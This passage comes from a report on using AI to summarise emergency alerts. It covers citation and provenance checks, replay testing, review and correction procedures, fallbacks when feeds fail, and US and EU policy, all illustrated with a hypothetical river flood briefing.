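The run with the highest human-judged support came from Crucible, a system that Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) describe in *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Crucible writes questions that the report should answer, finds a passage that answers each one, and writes one sentence from that passage with one citation. It avoids condensing several passages together because that can break the link between a sentence and its source.

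On an earlier collection, adding a verification step raised Crucible's citation support from 59.5% to 93.2%. But the step used the same prompts as the automatic judge, which Dietz and colleagues warn may explain the near-perfect score. The gap between automatic and human scores in RAGTIME suggests their caution was justified, although the automatic judge was more lenient than the human assessors with nearly every run.

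A system also has to handle sentences that fail its check. WueRAG, a RAGTIME entry in NIST's *Proceedings* (2025), deletes any sentence it cannot verify. On the Lenn, this could remove the false claim about Alderton Bridge, but it would leave the duty officer with no information about either bridge. Flagging the gap and sending someone back to the messages would be better.

#### Copying and paraphrasing

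RAG4Reports, a 2026 workshop, set a similar task using the same news collection. According to the workshop's *RAG for Report Generation*, each sentence in a submitted report came with the identifiers of the documents it cited and a confidence score for each citation. An agency could use the same format for its provenance records.

In *Crucible @ Rag4Reports*, Dietz and Yang report that Crucible reached 96.5% sentence support when it copied passages word for word and 68.4% when it condensed them. Copying also covered slightly more of the required facts (47.0% compared with 42.5%), partly because the copied passages contained useful details besides the answer to the question. These are automatic scores, and a copied sentence is almost always supported by the passage it came from, so a high score for copying doesn't show that the sentence is current or true. Another team's run covered 46.9%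 of the facts but supported only 3.6% of its sentences, so readers would have had almost no way to check the information.

The workshop also tested automatic judges by comparing their rankings of RAGTIME systems with a reference ranking. The best judge had a correlation of 0.636, meaning it put about 82% of pairs of systems in the same order as the reference. Six of the judges did worse than ranking the systems by report length, so an agency should test an automatic citation checker against human judgments before relying on it.

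### Checking the flood briefing in both directions

A forward check starts with each statement in the briefing and looks for the messages behind it:

| Statement | Messages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The river is still flooding | 1, 12 | Supported |
| The level is 4.3 metres and rising | 12 | Supported |
| Multiple reports indicate that Corran Dam has failed | 3, 6, 8 | Three reposts of one post |
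| Alderton Bridge closed because of floodwater | None | Message 9 gives pier damage |
| Alderton Bridge has reopened | None | Message 9 gives it as closed |
| About 340 homes are without power | 10 | Supported |
| A rest centre is open at Alderton School | 7 | Supported |
| Rain should ease from midday | 4 | Supported |

The table shows that no message supports either claim about Alderton Bridge. It also shows that "multiple reports" refers to one rumour, provided the software recorded where each repost came from. If it had recorded only which accounts posted the messages, the rumour about the dam would appear to have three sources.

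The forward check can't reveal that Rowan House is missing, because no statement mentions it. A reverse check starts with the messages and looks for the statements that used them. It finds four unused messages:

| Unused message | Explanation |
|---|---|
| 2: Alder Bridge closed | Message 11 replaced it |
| 5: Rowan House asks for evacuation | None |
| 9: Alderton Bridge closed | None |
| 11: Alder Bridge reopened | None |

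The three unexplained messages contain three of the four facts the duty officer needed. Someone can find these messages without first deciding that Rowan House matters, because they only have to check what happened to each message.

Checking every unused message works for 12 messages, but in a stream of 12,000 almost every message would be unused. The agency would have to limit the check to certain kinds, such as requests for rescue, road closures and official warnings. At five seconds each, a person could read 60 requests for rescue in five minutes. The agency should record an outcome for each one: a statement in the briefing, a later message that resolved it, or the name of the person who decided to leave it out. If the software also records which stage dropped a message, developers will know which stage to fix.

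The reverse check depends on accurate links. If the matching software lists message 11 as the source of the false claim that Alderton Bridge has reopened, that message will no longer appear as unused. The check also can't find a call that never reached the system.

### What a citation cannot prove

A citation can point to a real message that doesn't support the sentence citing it, as happened with many claims in the humanitarian reports of Decostanzi and colleagues. Software that only checks whether the message exists won't catch this error, and neither will readers who don't open the message.

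A statement can also match its cited source when the source is false, as might happen with the rumour about Corran Dam. The record could show that nobody knows who wrote the original post and that the dam's operator has sent nothing, but not whether the dam has failed.

A digital signature lets a recipient confirm which sender's key signed a message and that nobody has changed the message since. CAP allows signatures but does not require them. OASIS says software must not reject a signed alert just because it cannot verify the signature, though it should inform the user. This makes sense for public warnings, since blocking a real one could lead to deaths. But people reading a briefing may not learn that verification failed unless the software copies the failure into the provenance record.

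A message with a valid signature can still be false. A faulty river gauge can sign the wrong water level, and an official can sign a false alarm sent by mistake. The signature covers only the original message, not a sentence that a model writes from it. If the police had signed message 11, the signature would show that they had announced the reopening of Alder Bridge, but a briefing could still cite that message while directing an ambulance over Alderton Bridge.

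## Testing, review and rules before a briefing is issued

An emergency office can use replay testing to check its briefing software before the next emergency. The office gives the software the alerts from a past emergency, in their original order, and compares its briefings with what people later established. Replaying an old flood, for example, can show whether the software confuses two bridges.

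### Replaying past emergencies

For the River Lenn, staff would write down the facts a duty officer needed at 08:35 before seeing any output. That list should include the call from Rowan House even if the software has no access to emergency calls, because otherwise the test would not count its absence from the briefing as an omission. Staff would turn off web search, because a page written the next day would give away the answers. They would then release the twelve messages to the software at the times they arrived and read the briefing it produced at 08:35.

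The official record is useful, but it can't be the only standard. It may include facts nobody could have known at 08:35, such as the final number of flooded homes, and some of its figures may be wrong. Staff should therefore mark whether each official fact appeared in the alerts. Developers need to fix the software if it missed a fact that was in the alerts, but if the fact was never there, the office needs another source.

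A model may also reproduce details of a famous disaster from its training data. Given the first alerts from the 2010 Haiti earthquake, it could add a death toll that none of them contained. Small local emergencies are safer for testing, as are past disasters with the names and numbers changed. SAPEA's proposal for shared European tests of crisis AI includes protection against this kind of contamination.

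SAPEA notes that flood forecasting software can work in one river basin but fail in another with different sensors or historical data. An office should therefore test its summary software by replaying several kinds of past emergency and adding invented ones for events it has never faced, such as a dam failure. It should also ask an officer to write a briefing from the same alerts by the same deadline, to compare how many facts the officer and the software miss.

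#### How many misses to allow

The office should decide before the replay how many critical facts the software may miss. Zero is the obvious limit for requests for rescue, but a short test with no misses proves little. Suppose the software misses 1% of critical facts on average, and the misses are independent. The chance that it gets through 50 facts without a miss is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6

So it would pass more often than not. The test would need 299 facts before software with that miss rate had less than a 5% chance of a perfect score:

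0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495

Testing on 300 critical facts, at five per emergency, would take 60 emergencies. Few counties have complete records of that many, but a group of counties could pool theirs. They would need to repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or a feed changed.

Some evidence supports replay testing. CrisisFACTS and Kumar's study both ran software on past disasters and found serious gaps. Neither tested whether a system that does well on past disasters is safe in a new one. A fixed limit on missed facts is only a recommendation, although Asgari and colleagues removed major omissions from their medical notes after counting them separately.

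### Releasing a briefing

Software that has passed its tests will still make mistakes, so each briefing needs a release procedure. This one for the Lenn combines published advice with the findings on where errors arise:

| Step | Example | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Check high-consequence statements at the source | Read the messages about both bridges and call the dam's operator | Some |
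| Mark what is unknown | "Depth of water at Rowan House: not reported" | A little |
| Have a named person approve the briefing | The duty officer's name and the time appear at the top | Advice only |
| Log corrections and send them to every reader | "08:50 correction: Alderton Bridge is closed" | Advice only |
| Fall back to raw alerts if something fails | The screen shows rescue requests and road closures unedited | Advice only |

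#### Checks at the source

Going back to the original data stopped the operation against the Chinese ship. Staff at ACCORD, a department of the Austrian Red Cross that compiles information for asylum cases, have also caught invented details in summaries drafted by a version of ChatGPT. *How are humanitarian organisations using AI for research*, a 2026 study for ACCORD, describes this but doesn't give the number of errors that staff found or missed. Edwards, Cryan and Ali-Asghar-Lokhandwala wrote it as master's students at the London School of Economics, after interviewing a small number of organisations and experts.

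Their advice is to treat every AI summary as a draft and compare it with the original. One advocacy organisation they interviewed has two people check each AI-assisted draft. If each person caught 80% of errors independently, only 4% would get past both:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

The second reviewer may check less carefully after seeing that the first has approved the draft, so the real figure is probably higher. Hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer would help.

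Few offices have time to check every statement this way. If each check takes a minute and six of a briefing's 40 statements concern routes, rescues or evacuations, checking only those takes six minutes instead of 40.

The office should decide in advance which statements belong on that short list. SAPEA argues that people should set thresholds for action and priorities before a crisis, whatever tool they use during it, so that they can justify their decisions afterwards. It cites the trial that followed the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, as a warning of the legal risks of not separating uncertain forecasts from the rules for acting on them. On the Lenn, one such rule might be to call the operator about any report of a dam failure, however unlikely it seems.

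#### Unknowns

A fixed list of questions in the briefing template makes it easier to mark what is unknown. The list could include who needs rescue, which roads are open and which places have not reported, with "not reported" printed when the alerts contain no answer. Du and colleagues found that models often drop hedges even when told to keep them, so prompts alone are not enough.

#### A name on the briefing

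Police forces face a similar problem with AI-drafted reports, including who answers for a mistake. Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?* (2026) covers a talk by Eric Atstupenas, general counsel to the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, who reminded police chiefs that "the software does not testify"; the officer who signed the report does. He told agencies to be ready to explain who wrote a report, whether anyone reviewed it, and whether they can prove how it was made.

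An emergency office could answer the last question only if it had saved the alerts, the model's draft and every later edit. Atstupenas also cited a Chicago case in which a federal judge questioned the credibility of immigration agents. At least one agent had used ChatGPT for a use-of-force report, and official accounts differed from the video. The case didn't establish a binding rule on AI-drafted reports, but it shows that a draft can later cause problems for the person who signed it.

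None of this shows that a signature reduces errors. Atstupenas warned that officers may start to skim after dozens of good drafts, and a duty officer with six seconds per statement can do little more than sign. SAPEA found no evidence yet on how much human control different crisis tasks need. A name at the top of the briefing gives readers someone to call, which may be its main practical value.

#### Corrections

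A correction should identify the briefing it replaces and go to everyone who received the original. The office's log should also record who found the error and which stage of the pipeline caused it. After a few months, staff could use the log to check whether the software keeps confusing places with similar names.

Edwards and colleagues recommend giving staff a way to report AI errors without fear of blame, and recording which tool staff used, for what purpose and at what stage. Both measures seem sensible, particularly where staff might otherwise hide their use of a chatbot.

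### When a feed or the model fails

Disasters cut power and internet connections, so the software is most likely to fail when the office needs it. RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, surveyed the market for AI products that could help American emergency managers. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 78% of the products need a continuous connection, 11% can cope with short interruptions, and 10% can work fully offline.

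Most products run on the company's own servers, so they may fail even when the local connection is good. Technical help may not be available when that happens, since 68% of the companies don't publicly advertise round-the-clock support. Jensen and colleagues suggest that buyers ask what happens if the connection drops for ten minutes during an emergency, or for a day.

The office can fall back on raw alerts only if it can still access them. If the alerts are stored on the same remote server as the model, a lost connection cuts off both. The office therefore needs a local copy of the alerts and simple software that can display rescue requests, road closures and official warnings in order of arrival.

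A failed feed is harder to notice than a failed model, because if no police messages arrive after 08:20, the police may have nothing new to report or the connection may be down. Each feed could send an automatic test signal every minute, and the briefing could show a line such as "Police feed down since 08:21" when the signals stop. The last briefing should also show how old it is, so that nobody reading it at 11:00 assumes the road closures from 08:35 are current.

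Staff need practice at working without the model. SAPEA warns that people who rely heavily on language models can lose their critical skills and their own awareness of the situation. An office that has used AI briefings for two years may have new officers who have never put together a picture from raw messages. An occasional exercise with the model switched off would be an easy way to reveal this lack of experience.

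### What agencies can buy and what they allow

The RAND survey found 1,179 products from 717 companies that might be useful in emergency management. More than 40% are general-purpose tools with no features designed for emergencies. Fewer than 1%, or at most 11 products, are claimed to follow either of two well-known standards for managing AI. These are ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for which outside auditors can certify compliance, and a voluntary NIST framework, which has no certification.

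Some companies may follow these standards without advertising it. A certificate would show only that a company manages its AI in an orderly way, not that its software would pick up the call from Rowan House. Nearly three-quarters of the products have a record of use at several sites or in several countries, but Jensen and colleagues point out that this isn't evidence of performance either. They worked from public information and did not test any products.

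The questions they say still need research include whether language models can effectively support emergency management. They also propose an independent clearinghouse to evaluate products, like the magazine *Consumer Reports*. The clearinghouse would be a good place for counties to pool their replay tests, and it could share the results with offices that can't afford to run their own.

#### A pilot that stopped early

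In the same pilot that produced their translation prototype, ReliefWeb and Dataminr tried to extract key figures from humanitarian reports, such as the number of people affected and funding totals. The software would have passed these figures to other services without anyone having to read the reports first. Neither it nor the translator reached production.

ReliefWeb says the work raised harder questions about consistency and validation, which it would have to resolve before any launch. It doesn't describe these questions, but the two death tolls in the Haiti report suggest one. Software could extract both numbers correctly and still leave out the dates and speakers that explain the difference. The code is available, so another organisation could work on these problems.

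#### Policy and practice

Most emergency agencies' written policies forbid generative AI, but Jeannette Sutton told Grist that emergency managers in her training sessions often bring good alerts they drafted in seconds with ChatGPT or Gemini. Official use is more cautious, and none of the around one hundred government agencies and school districts that have contracts with EM1 uses its software to automate extreme weather alerts.

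Aid organisations have a similar gap. Edwards and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which about 70% of humanitarian workers used AI tools every week, while fewer than a quarter of their organisations had a formal AI policy. They recommend that each organisation keep a list of approved tools and review it regularly. This seems more realistic than a ban, since it gives staff an alternative to their personal accounts.

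United Nations principles from 2022 call for oversight, impact assessments and due diligence when agencies use AI. According to SAPEA, OCHA's own guidelines on data responsibility stress collecting as little data as possible, storing it securely and deleting it on time. Those are important protections for people in a crisis, but an office could follow them fully and still issue a briefing with errors, such as one that sends an ambulance over the wrong bridge.

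The US Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), has a revised AI directive that took effect in September 2026. It requires human oversight of "high-impact" uses of AI. According to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*, a use is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect areas such as health and safety. A briefing that FEMA used as its main reason to send rescue teams would seem to qualify, but one that gave background to people with several other sources probably would not.

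The department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement in the directive, but must document the reasons and comply with the law and government-wide policy. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule", and objected that waivers need no independent review and have no expiry date. The directive covers the department's own AI, so it would not have applied to the county manager in Alabama.

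### Whether the EU's AI Act covers summaries

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The list in Annex III includes AI meant to evaluate and classify emergency calls, to dispatch emergency services or set their priorities, and to triage emergency patients. The list does not specifically mention summaries, and SAPEA reads it as excluding general situational awareness tools unless they directly affect dispatch.

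The answer therefore depends on what the software is for. A weekly report for donors would fall outside the category. Software that summarises each emergency call and ranks it by urgency would almost certainly fall inside, because the ranking sets priorities. The Lenn briefing is a harder case because it doesn't rank anything, but the duty officer uses it to decide where ambulances go. Leaving out Rowan House therefore has much the same effect as ranking it last.

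The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) have a section on emergency calls and dispatch. The Commission says its examples are not exhaustive, so classifying a borderline tool may still require legal advice.

None of these duties applies yet. An amendment has moved the start date for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a note by the law firm Orrick. The Slovenian regulator AKOS also gives the December 2027 date.

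Agencies may need the extra time. The Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, good data, records of their operation and human oversight, but SAPEA found that many crisis tools, including reporting assistants based on language models, don't yet fully meet these requirements. It also found that developers and agencies don't consistently provide human review or test it under stress. The Act exempts military and national security systems, so it might not cover a case like the Chinese ship one in an EU country.

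### The dispute over full automation

The release procedure works only if someone is available to carry it out. *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management* (Greenberg and Anderson, 2026) reports that more than half of local emergency management agencies in the US have no more than one full-time employee, and nearly a quarter have no dedicated staff. If these agencies must have two people check every briefing, they will not be able to issue any.

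If a flood begins at 03:00 while the only emergency manager is asleep, the choice may be between an unchecked briefing and none until morning. This is the best argument for letting software publish without approval. Executives at EM1 also told Grist that their model already writes better alerts than almost any human emergency manager. They have an interest in saying so, and Sutton, who praised the model's San Juan River alert, did the research that the company used to train it.

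Opponents reply that a draft should not carry an agency's authority until someone has checked it. Readers will reasonably assume that a briefing with the county's name on it reflects what the county knows. If it sends people towards a damaged bridge, they may hesitate over the next warning, even if it is correct. Experts also told Grist that easier drafting could lead agencies to send more alerts, so that people start to ignore them. The emergency managers and other experts whom Greenberg and Anderson consulted identified 40 possible uses for AI, but worried about inaccurate models and a loss of oversight.

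Reviewers' inexperience makes the dispute harder to settle. Disaster experts told Grist that a seasoned manager can use a chatbot to work faster, while a beginner in a hurry won't know how to judge its output. The places with the strongest case for automation are therefore likely to have the least capable reviewers. Supporters of automation can fairly say that a beginner's approval adds little safety, but without it there may be no safeguard to keep the model's mistakes from reaching the public.

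Much of the disagreement goes away if the office separates forwarding a message from making a claim. Software could send the Rowan House call to the ambulance service at 06:45, word for word and with its source, without anyone's approval. The claim would then be the care home's and not the county's. This would be as fast as an automatic briefing, and the model could not change the name of a bridge. The software might still forward the wrong messages or miss the right one, so it would need its own replay tests.

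The need for speed is a much stronger argument for automatic sorting and forwarding than for automatic publication. If an office has nobody on duty overnight, a neighbouring county or a state operations centre could approve its briefings. If that is impossible, an automatic briefing may be better than no briefing, provided it is clearly marked as unchecked and shows the original message beside every statement about a route or a rescue.
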